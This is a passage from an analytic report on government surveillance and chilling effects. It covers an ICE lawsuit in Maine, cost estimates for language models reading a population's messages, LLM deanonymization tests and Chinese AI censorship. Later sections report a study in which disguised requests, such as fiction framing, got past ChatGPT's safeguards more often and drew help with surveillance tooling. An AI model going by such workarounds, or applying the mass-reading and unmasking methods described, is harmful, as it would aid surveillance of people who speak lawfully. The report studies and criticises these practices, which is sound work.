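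The Maine plaintiffs still have a better argument than those in *Clapper*, who could not find out whether the NSA was listening. In Maine, agents told the people concerned, on video, what they were doing. The suit therefore makes separate claims about the data and the threats, which Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) sets out. Only the data claims depend on what the government recorded, because an official who threatens someone for lawful filming may violate the First Amendment even if the threat is empty. In March, the plaintiffs' obstacle was proving that the threats would happen again.

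### The letter to Congress

In a letter on 21 April, Todd Lyons answered questions from 12 Democratic members of Congress about what information DHS keeps on protesters. Joffe-Block published the letter's contents in June. Lyons repeated that ICE had no database of US citizens who protest against it. He also denied that DHS was keeping a "separate, standalone database" of people whom agents had encountered but not arrested.

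He then acknowledged that ICE had collected biographic and biometric information at protests involving alleged crimes. It did so when it reasonably believed people were involved in possible offences, and to protect officers. If agents did not arrest someone, he wrote, the information was "treated as an official government record".

Scarlet Kim, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who represents observers in other states, pointed out that Lyons had not ruled out putting these records in existing databases. An agency can find protesters without keeping a separate list of them, just as a hospital can find its diabetic patients in seconds by searching its files for the diagnosis.

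Lyons described collecting information only when agents suspected an offence or a danger to officers, which would exclude people who merely watched. DHS policy similarly bans records of how citizens use their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include records pertinent to authorised law enforcement. The protection depends on what officials regard as suspicious, and in July 2025 Noem had described videotaping agents during operations as "violence". An agent who agreed with her could record almost any observer and believe that the policy allowed it.

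Six days after the letter, Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, and their spouse, Carly Williams, also joined the suit. On 20 January, Pantos had stopped for a few minutes to watch agents while driving Williams's car. Hours later, Williams says, a man from DHS called her from a blocked number. He told her that Pantos should stop, because people who did that sort of thing were going on a domestic terrorist watchlist. In March, the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car, and a border officer took their phones and keys for about an hour. One of his first questions was whether Williams had the registration for her own car, which they had not brought.

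DHS declined to comment on the couple's story. Random border checks are common, but they do not easily explain why the officer asked about a car the couple were not driving. The couple concluded that a computer had linked their passports to the plate agents saw in January.

### What the plaintiffs say discovery found

Woodcock allowed limited discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. On 2 October the plaintiffs used the results to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until the case ends. The following account is theirs, from Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026).

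The agent who called Williams had created a record on her in an investigative database, and that record led to the border stop. He tried to create one on Hilton but failed. He did create records describing other observers at Home Depot as "professional protestors". If this is right, the government's search in March correctly found no entry for Hilton, but the result was misleading as evidence that the threat had been empty, because the agent had tried to create an entry and failed.

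The plaintiffs also say that the practice had official approval. When one team reported leading observers away, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." A government witness testified that agents who lead observers home are acting "within their scope", and that threatening to designate someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. The plaintiffs say no agent was disciplined. In June an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and stopped conspicuously outside.

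*ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) reports that the records are in Investigative Case Management, a system built by the software company Palantir. Agents can use it to search for people by hundreds of categories, including tattoos and data from license plate readers, according to a WIRED article quoted by FlowingData. Because it is a general system for investigations, Todd Lyons could truthfully deny having a separate database of protesters while the system held records on some of them.

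AI seems to have contributed little to these records. An agent decided that Williams or a stranger in a car park belonged in the system and chose the label. Software then made the record much more useful, because an officer at a border crossing could see what a colleague in Maine had recorded two months earlier. Interpretation was again the crudest of the four steps of monitoring. The record was on Williams, who owned the car but had not been observing anyone that morning.

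It is unclear how many people the agents recorded. The Stochastic Parrot's *A Court Filing Says ICE Kept Dossiers on Its Watchers* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, cites WIRED's report that the plaintiffs count six observers and the government eight. If both sides are counting the same thing, they agree that records exist but disagree on how many. Discovery covered agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. Multiplying the plaintiffs' six by 12 would give about 70 people for the whole operation, but that is probably too high, since the lawyers examined these two teams because of their contact with the plaintiffs.

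According to the same comparison, DHS has called the case meritless and asked the court to dismiss it. Outsiders cannot easily weigh its defence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports in *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026) that much of the evidence is sealed or redacted, as are most of the government's reasons for keeping it secret. The Press Herald asked Woodcock on 23 October to open the files. In late November, Protect Democracy still listed no ruling on the injunction.

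The plaintiffs have now asked for a narrower order, to address Woodcock's objection that their first request was too vague. They have also offered new evidence to answer his doubts about whether there was a policy. The order would require the government to archive Williams's records, remove her label, and refrain from using data gathered from lawful observing against any of the four plaintiffs. It would also ban the watchlist threats and the practice of leading people home. In September the advocacy group Common Cause filed a similar lawsuit over the surveillance and intimidation of observers across the country (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*).

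### What the observers stopped doing

Pantos and Williams have stopped observing. Hilton and Fagan have cut back or started taking precautions, according to their lawyers. The lawyers do not give details in the public part of the motion's introduction. They need to show harm, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

Hilton sounded more defiant soon after the encounter. She told Allen, a court reporter for the *Portland Press Herald*, that it had been frightening but that she would keep watching. She said documenting arrests seemed more important the more agents tried to stop people from doing it. Both accounts could be true, since a person can resolve to continue and still go out less often, particularly after an agent has parked outside their house.

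The couple who stopped completely had received a call at home from someone who knew Williams's name, while the two who continued had been threatened in public by masked strangers. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits Penney's view that personal threats have a stronger chilling effect. Pantos also said they faced additional risks as a queer couple.

Pantos told Joffe-Block that they had felt too scared to observe again after the phone call in January. Their first real evidence of a record came two months later, at the border stop. Pantos therefore stopped observing because of a belief they could not check at the time.

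### Why the threat worked and the denial did not

A threat can deter observers even if it doesn't convince them. Suppose watching an arrest is worth 10 to someone, and being on a list would do them 200 worth of harm through border stops and worry. Under the decision rule, they will stay at home if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the agent is telling the truth. Few people could be 95% sure that a federal agent who had just photographed their number plate was bluffing. If every threat had been empty, as the government first argued, the agents would still have gained from deterring observers, through a small panopticon bluff.

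The denial could do little to undo this, because DHS was likely to issue one whether or not the list existed. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the list exists. They believe DHS is certain to deny it if it doesn't exist, and 90% likely to deny it if it does. After hearing the denial, they should put the chance at 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47%, which is still far above the 5% that would be enough to keep them at home.

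Neither the agents' threats nor DHS's denial was a reliable guide to who had a record. The agents threatened Hilton and Fagan in person, but the government found no entry for either. Williams had a record, on the plaintiffs' account, although the caller had warned only that Pantos might go on a list. Agents were recording observers, but no "domestic terrorist watchlist" of the kind they described has come to light. DHS denied having a particular kind of database, while observers wanted to know whether the government had a file on them, so anyone who took the denial to mean that agents weren't recording observers was mistaken.

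A search under an observer's own name would be more informative than either statement. Hilton and Fagan got one in March only because they had sued, and it covered only the databases that ICE and HSI searched.

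## Language models as monitoring tools

In Maine, agents had to decide which observers were worth recording. A large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text, can read every message it receives, summarise it and guess what the writer meant. Older monitoring software relied heavily on lists of forbidden words, which people could evade by using other words.

Governments could now use language models to read messages that they once had to pay people to read. Many people may still assume, as was reasonable then, that nobody has time to read theirs.

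### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, and each message is 25 tokens long:

50,000,000 × 40 × 25 = 50 billion tokens a day

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, a small model for routine work, at 10 cents per million tokens of input. That was at most half the price of its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At that price, reading all 50 billion tokens costs $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, which is less than four cents per person.

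The model's instructions and answers add little to the cost. Suppose the software submits each person's messages once a day with 500 tokens of instructions, and the model replies with a 20-token verdict. OpenAI charges one cent per million tokens for instructions it has already stored and 50 cents per million for output, so the instructions add $250 a day and the verdicts $500, for a total of $750. Doing the same job would take more than 300,000 human readers, each working eight hours a day at 250 words a minute.

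A government might not be able to use OpenAI's service for this, because AI companies restrict some kinds of surveillance. But it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers and pay for hardware and electricity instead. OpenAI's price would then be only a rough guide to its costs.

Reading the same messages with GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, would cost $500,000 a day. But Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of any given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Their estimate, made for the research group Epoch AI, is based on scores on tests of mathematics, science and games. If prices kept falling at that rate for two years, reading the messages with a model as good as Astra would cost about $3,000 a day.

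That forecast is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to real costs. Other estimates vary widely. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. At the 3.23-fold rate, the Astra figure would still be about $48,000 a day after two years, which most governments could afford.

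### Two million false flags a day

The 50 million people send 2 billion messages a day. If the model wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, it would produce 2 million false flags a day. The average person would be wrongly flagged about 15 times a year.

An official who spends three minutes on each flag can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so checking all 2 million daily flags would take 12,500 officials. The Xinjiang authorities sent far more officials than that, 200,000, to visit and monitor residents. Visiting 2 million people a day would be much harder than checking the flags.

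A stronger model could recheck the flagged messages before officials review them. If GPT-6 Astra read each one with 2,000 tokens of the surrounding conversation, it would process 4 billion tokens at a cost of $40,000. If it removed 95% of the false flags, 100,000 false flags would remain, enough work for 625 officials. Cheaper reading therefore eases the calibration dilemma but does not remove it, because both models might misread the same private joke.

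Software can delete a post, suspend an account or send a warning as soon as a model flags a message, without involving an official. A government that settles for these actions can tolerate far more mistakes than one that wants to arrest people, because each mistake does it little harm.

The government also needs access to the messages. Anyone can collect public posts, but end-to-end encryption stops the company that carries a private message from reading it. Legal and internal rules can also limit access. Police in the southern Chinese city that Chen and Zhan studied needed approval from a provincial command centre to see WeChat data, even though a model could have read it for almost nothing.

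### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

People who post under false names have relied on the effort it takes to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that protection remains. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person.

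The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. When they required 99% of the matches to be correct, their method found 45% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older technique.

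Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link their account to their real name have little reason to hide other details. The agent did worse on partly redacted interviews with scientists. It appeared to name 9 of 33 people correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers could not confirm every match.

Identifying writers is also still expensive compared with reading their messages. If each of the 2 million wrongly flagged messages came from a different pseudonymous account, finding the writers would cost $2 million to $8 million a day, at least 400 times as much as reading everyone's messages with Luna. A government would probably reserve such searches for selected critics. Where people must register phones and accounts with an identity number, as in China, the government would seldom need them.

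### What governments are known to do

The clearest evidence of routine use comes from Chinese censorship. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the censoring. Systems scan huge amounts of content, flag possible violations and delete banned material within seconds. But companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements, according to the report's review of more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. The report also counts older software that only sorts content into categories as AI, so language models don't do all of this work.

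Ryan and colleagues also report that the Chinese government is developing models to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some of them. Most commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the task, so for now the government's software may work least well on text written by some of the people the government watches most closely.

Chinese police have also adopted DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe plans to analyse video, combine case files and predict trouble. They say that most of these uses were still pilots, that police mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents, and that local policing still depended heavily on human labour. They cite a 2024 book for the last two points. It can support the claim about labour, but it is too early to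 be good evidence of how police used DeepSeek in 2025.

An official at the Chinese company iFlytek said its police software could infer when someone was talking about a crime in a roundabout way, according to The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. If this works, coded language offers less protection than it did against keyword lists, but a seller's description doesn't show that it works. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC) describes profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they have taken any public action. Even if such profiles exist, they could predict very little.

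### Operation Peer Review

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, which probably originated in China and were used to promote and review surveillance tools. According to the report, the operators wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which they said collected posts from platforms including X, Facebook and Telegram and looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that they had sent their findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in countries including the United States, Germany and Britain.

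One operator used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, but OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its models. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI could not verify the sales pitches and did not know whether anyone had used the code. The case is good evidence that someone was building and selling a tool for monitoring protesters, but not that the tool found any.

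OpenAI learned of the tool only because its makers also used ChatGPT for programming and sales pitches. If they had used a downloaded model for that work too, no AI company would have seen any of it. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many exist.

Police in the United States certainly monitor lawful posts, but the evidence that they use language models to do so is weaker. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin from an intelligence-sharing centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The centre had gathered social media posts against AI data centres, including references to the science fiction novel *Dune*, and warned that extremists were probably interested in attacking the buildings. It acknowledged having no specific information about any such plan in the area. A person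 could misread a joke about *Dune* as easily as a model could, so the bulletin does not show that police used a language model. The unidentified AI tools in the visa programme may or may not include language models.

### Whether ChatGPT helps to build surveillance tools

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested whether an ordinary user could get similar help. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT. They covered seven areas, including camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and inferring private facts about people. Half were plain, and half used tricks meant to get around the model's safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction.

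ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 73 of 110 overall. It helped most often with systems that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 requests) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). One person judged all the answers. Judgements from two other AI models, used as a check, matched that person's between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time.

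The study developed its requests by trial and error to find out what kinds of help ChatGPT could give, so the 66% total does not mean that the model helps with two-thirds of all surveillance requests. Many of the tasks also have legitimate uses. A design for a camera network could serve a railway station or a secret police force, and the scoring did not measure how dangerous an answer was. The two halves covered different tasks, so comparing them cannot show how well the tricks worked.

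Hussain thinks that a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without ChatGPT, but that a government with little technical expertise could gain a meaningful advantage from it. The study did not compare ChatGPT's answers with what a web search would find, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

The evidence on language models and related AI systems varies greatly in strength from task to task.

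| Task | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Deleting banned posts | In use in China, with human reviewers (Ryan and colleagues) |
| Drafting police documents | Reported in use in China (Cheung and Lau) |
| Helping to write monitoring software | Used by at least one operator (OpenAI) and shown in tests (Hussain) |
| Naming pseudonymous writers | Shown in tests (Lermen and colleagues) |
| Monitoring opinion in minority languages | In development in China, with some testing (Ryan and colleagues) |
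| Understanding veiled references to crime | Claimed by a seller (The New York Times) |
| Reading a whole country's private messages | Only inferred, from prices |

### What people believe and what they tell chatbots

Researchers seem to have done little to measure what the public thinks governments do with language models. The nearest evidence is about privacy in general. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and the average rating was higher than for emails. Respondents also tended to disagree that their own chats would stay private.

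These respondents were aware of privacy risks, but they may have been thinking of hackers or advertisers rather than the police. People can also know that somebody could open their messages without realising that software can cheaply read everyone's. Elsewhere, people may already believe that governments can monitor more than they actually can. An activist quoted in a UN report on surveillance, as summarised by HRIC, said of China that "we know that everyone is followed". Public belief therefore probably lags behind governments' capabilities in some places but not in others.

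Chatbots raise a new surveillance concern because people explain their problems to them in full sentences. A search for a clinic leaves the person's reason unclear, but a user may tell a chatbot why they need one. If the user is logged in, the company may also know who they are.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that American women told chatbots sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health. They wanted personal advice, and the chatbots' follow-up questions drew out more. The researchers know of no evidence that popular chatbots actively watch users for the authorities, but companies must comply when police obtain a legal order for someone's data. OpenAI also examines some conversations for its own purposes, since its account of the Peer Review operation describes what the operators typed.

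This is evidence of disclosure rather than self-censorship, but it comes from women who used chatbots for this purpose. The study would have missed women who were too afraid to ask, and the participants may have left out details they would have told a doctor.

AI companies could test for a chilling effect with records they already hold. After news that police had used someone's chat history as evidence, a company could check whether the number of lawful questions on related subjects fell suddenly, as Penney did with Wikipedia. Daily counts and a comparison with unrelated subjects would avoid some of the problems that weakened his study.

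### Schneier and Penney's warning

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jonathon Penney expect AI to make chilling effects much worse. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay on Schneier's website, they predict that systems will detect almost any offence, link it to the person's official record, and notify both the person and the authorities at once. They compare these systems to speed cameras that can enforce any rule.

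Their argument builds on Penney's four factors: observation, personal threats, uncertainty and authority. They say AI can combine all four because it can analyse people's writing and movements, which once required human analysts. They also think each additional factor strengthens the chilling effect.

The low cost of reading and the tests by Lermen and colleagues support their claim about analysts. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Reminders of surveillance have had small effects in experiments, such as 3.3 percentage points in Karpa's, and traffic to Wikipedia's terrorism articles fell after the Snowden disclosures but eventually recovered. Neither case involved an AI system that punished people, so Schneier and Penney could still be right about such systems. Karpa's experiment and the Swiss one did not vary the four factors separately, so they cannot show whether the effects are additive.

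Schneier and Penney's main example is a Chinese man blacklisted for unpaid loans. Cameras in Beijing recognised him at an intersection, and a billboard showed his name and identity number. This use of face recognition is frightening, but it identified someone the authorities had already listed. They add that similar systems across China are being integrated with social credit, although SCCEI found that most local schemes do not watch people in real time.

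Iran offers a closer test of Schneier and Penney's prediction. The Nazer app's instant warnings combined observation, a personal threat and state authority, yet many women still went bareheaded. Schneier and Penney could reply that Iran punished only a small share of these women, and that a system that caught everyone would have frightened more of them.

Instant notices might also weaken one of Penney's factors, uncertainty. A driver who is fined every time they speed soon learns exactly what the camera punishes. Speech rules are harder to learn this way, because terms like "extremism" or "hostile attitudes" are vague and a model will misread some messages. It would probably flag people who discuss politics by mistake most often, since a joke about the president looks more like dissent than a joke about football. Even an inaccurate system could therefore give people a reason to avoid politics,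 because doing so would lower their risk of a false flag.

Schneier and Penney also argue that surveillance could stop social progress. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use were once illegal and widely considered immoral, and attitudes changed partly because some people broke the law and others saw that little harm followed. Strictly speaking, a chilling effect deters legal conduct, so this argument goes further. The harm also doesn't depend on whether people believe they are being watched, because a system that caught every offence could prevent such changes in attitude even if nobody was afraid to break the law.

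## Whether exaggerated warnings restrain governments or help them

People who warn about AI surveillance, such as Schneier and Penney, usually want governments to limit it. Voters and lawmakers read these warnings, but so do people who are deciding whether to sign a petition. An exaggerated warning may therefore make a law limiting surveillance more likely and also frighten people out of speaking.

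Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The fair comparison is with an accurate warning, because critics could have published that instead. Exaggerating does more good than harm only if

q × R > F

Here, q is how much the exaggeration raises the chance of an effective legal limit, R is the number of people the limit would free to speak, and F is the number the exaggeration silences. If a limit would free 40,000 people and the exaggeration silences 1,000, the exaggeration must raise the chance of the limit by more than 1,000/40,000, or 2.5 percentage points. A limit may also prevent wrongful arrests, which would lower the required increase.

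Nobody seems to have measured q or F for a real warning. The answer is clearer where the public cannot change the law. Iranians cannot vote for a ban on police cameras, so an exaggerated report about those cameras will probably add to their fear but do little to restrain the government, unless it persuades other countries to stop selling the equipment.

### The case for loud warnings

Legislators seldom limit surveillance unless voters are worried about it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) recounts how Congress reformed and later closed the NSA's programme for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after Snowden revealed it. The reports about that programme were accurate, whereas early reports about PRISM overstated the NSA's access to company servers, and Congress renewed PRISM's legal basis in 2018 and 2024. The phone records case shows that alarm can lead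 to reform without exaggeration, but the comparison doesn't prove that accuracy helped, because the programmes differed in other ways, including that PRISM targets foreigners.

Critics also cannot say exactly what a secret programme does, and may wait years for proof. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Anyone who had guessed this without evidence would have been right. But secrecy also hides a system's weaknesses, so it justifies considering a wide range of estimates rather than routinely choosing the highest.

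An exaggerated warning can also become accurate as technology improves. Reading everyone's messages once required hundreds of thousands of people, but language models can now do it cheaply. Waiting to warn is risky too, because surveillance equipment is hard to remove. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief by Hillman and McCalpin for the American research institute CSIS, notes that high replacement costs may lock governments into the Chinese company's policing systems. This is the strongest argument for warning early, but it only supports saying that police could soon do something. Readers have a reason to stay silent today only if they are told that police can already do it.

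### Local bans on police face recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition. The ordinance warned that the technology threatened people's ability to "live free of continuous government monitoring". This was more reasonable as a forecast than as a description of the city at the time, because San Francisco's police said they were not using face recognition.

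Campaigners for such bans also argued that the software made too many mistakes. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Because the test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, a false match rate of about one in 480,000 was enough to produce these errors. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches with a confidence score of 80%, while the company recommended 99% for police work. But 80% was the software's default setting, so the test showed what could happen if police didn't change it.

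In June 2020 the public learned that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams for theft after software wrongly matched his face to security footage. Boston's council voted the same week to ban the city's use of facial recognition. The vote also came around the time of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it is impossible to say how much the arrest or the fear of constant tracking contributed to the vote.

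Better software weakens arguments against surveillance that rely on its errors, but it makes warnings about constant tracking more accurate. A city that bans face recognition only because it fails has little reason to keep the ban once the technology works.

The bans did restrain the police, though incompletely. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, and that Austin police had received results from at least 13 searches. If those records are complete, the bans prevented most use. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020, then in 2022 let its police use it again to investigate violent crimes. Maine strictly limited its own officials' use of face recognition in 2021, but its law did not bind the federal agents who photographed observers there in 2026.

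These cases are good evidence that warnings can lead to limits on surveillance, but weak evidence that exaggerated warnings do, because the campaigns could also cite accurate tests and a wrongful arrest. Researchers do not seem to have checked whether people in cities with bans feel freer to protest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. The military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks under terms that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then demanded permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February 2026 and explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The table compares the main claims about surveillance with the public evidence.

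| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amodei: the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant | Strong evidence that it does. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads worldwide |
| Amodei: AI can turn such data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and at massive scale | Partial. Models can identify some pseudonymous writers, but no public test covers a whole population, and some people leave few records |
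| The Pentagon's chief technology officer: law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans | Depends on the definition. The Pentagon does not count buying commercial data as mass domestic surveillance |

Amodei stated his legal claim with slightly more certainty than the law supports. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant when the government compels phone companies to hand over a week of location records, and in June 2026 it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies argue that the requirement does not apply to data they buy. According to Laperruque's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), no independent court has ruled on that argument.

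Amodei warned about what AI makes possible, but he did not say that the Pentagon was using Claude in this way. The privacy group EPIC cites a *New York Times* report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, which suggests the disagreement was about a real use. But *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) points out that most publicly reported surveillance has involved agencies such as the NSA and DHS, not necessarily the wider Pentagon. Concluding that the military was already profiling everyone would go beyond both the evidence and Amodei's statement.

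Anthropic had mixed incentives. An AI company advertises its product when it warns how powerful AI is, but in this case Anthropic also put a large contract at risk.

The warning changed some contract wording. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and, after public criticism, published further terms on 2 March. These bar "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data, and exclude intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Laperruque doubts that the wording achieves much. The government usually calls its bulk collection of Americans' data incidental rather than deliberate, and has long maintained that searching data it already holds is not surveillance.

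The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. In May it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, out of a "desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk, Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. By then the military was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October,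 according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

The dispute drew attention to data purchases. More than 130 organisations, including Tech Justice Law, urged congressional leaders to close what they call the data broker loophole. A bill to do so had already passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and similar bills were still pending in July 2026. In June the Trump administration replaced the rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but gives no details on how to ensure it.

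By July, public alarm had produced a partial contractual limit but no new law on data purchases. If Lin's finding is right, the government also made criticism riskier for other AI companies. Those companies agreed to lawful use, which fits that explanation, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to want the work.

### Fear and resignation

The main reason to think that exaggeration helps governments is Anastasopoulos and Lian's panopticon bluff, in which officials and companies portray AI as all-seeing and people censor even what the state cannot monitor. They call the state's gain from this extra self-censorship a "dictator's dividend". Critics who describe the system the same way would increase that gain without any effort by the state.

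The evidence for the three steps of this argument is uneven. Exaggerated reports can mislead people, as the social credit story did. Reminders of surveillance make some people less willing to speak, although the effects in experiments are small. The evidence does not show whether critics' reports frighten people much compared with arrests and official threats. In the American visa cases, professors attributed their silence to Öztürk's arrest, not to a critic's essay about AI. Critics' reports may matter more where the police make few visible arrests, but this is conjecture.

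Anastasopoulos and Lian want democracy advocates to publicise the systems' failures. They cite experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people became less willing to rely on a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes. But people cannot ignore police software that wrongly flags them the way they can ignore a bad forecast. News that a system misses most protesters should make people less afraid, while news that it picks out innocent people may frighten them more, even though staying silent would do little to protect them.

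Demystifying AI also means admitting what it can do. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli, in the interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that these tools are "tremendous for monitoring populations" in the short run. He also said that China was developing a social credit system that could track people's movements. Most local schemes do not work this way, so even a researcher who warns against exaggerating surveillance can repeat part of a popular story.

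Exaggeration can also reduce q by convincing people that resistance is pointless. The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for when people want to control what others know about them but feel unable to. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, reports a survey of 1,506 American adults. Of these, 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and had come to accept that they had little.

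Resignation differs from a chilling effect because a resigned person may keep posting, thinking the authorities already know everything. Exaggeration could therefore weaken a campaign without silencing anyone. However, the survey was about marketers, and people may be less resigned about governments they can vote out. It also did not test whether warnings cause resignation. Draper and Turow blame companies, saying that unreadable privacy policies and confusing settings encourage it. Information does not always make people withdraw, since the Austrian students who learned facts about data collection held back less over time.

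### When critics repeat what sellers say

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the charge that critics often exaggerate a technology's powers to make it seem more dangerous. It also cites research showing that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules, as the Xinjiang app largely was.

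*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies Vinsel's idea to emotion recognition, software that claims to read feelings from faces or voices. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried that such systems could help governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. If the systems cannot reliably read emotions, his warning supports their sellers' main claim. The article accepts that such warnings may rouse the public, but argues that rules written for an imaginary version of a technology will not protect people from the real one. The EU's ban on social scoring is an example of that risk, because it leaves out much of what China's actual system does.

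Legislators can ban a technology because it works badly. The EU's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble cites serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis. The ban does not cover the police, so it would not have addressed Merkley's worry.

Vinsel also complains that critics prefer to study the newest technologies instead of those that already cause harm, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*. The record of surveillance supports him, since a critic who wrote only about face recognition would have missed the authorities' use of number plates to find women in Iran and observers in Maine, and Zimbabwe's reliance on informers.

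Sellers' claims often go unchecked. Huawei sells "safe city" systems, which combine cameras, face and number plate recognition, and police command centres. In one presentation, Huawei said that a city had cut violent crime by 15% and raised "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2% to 98.3%. It didn't name the city or give dates, so nobody can check the figures.

The company claimed that crime in the areas of Kenya its systems covered fell by 46% in 2015. Hillman and McCalpin compared this with figures from Kenya's police, who reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities that received the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation.

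The comparison makes Huawei's figure doubtful but does not disprove it. The covered areas may have done better than the rest of each city, and people may report more crime when they expect the police to respond. The comparison also cannot show whether the cameras helped to identify protesters, since a system can fail to reduce theft and still track known activists. A defender of the systems told Quartz that police often keep the benefits quiet for security reasons. That might be true of individual investigations, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of reliable crime statistics, since Huawei itself publishes crime figures.

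Hillman and McCalpin found 73 safe city agreements in 52 countries by 2019, which suggests that sellers can find customers without help from critics. Critics who repeat that the cameras can track anyone may still make them more attractive to governments that want to do this, but there seems to be no direct evidence that criticism has increased sales.

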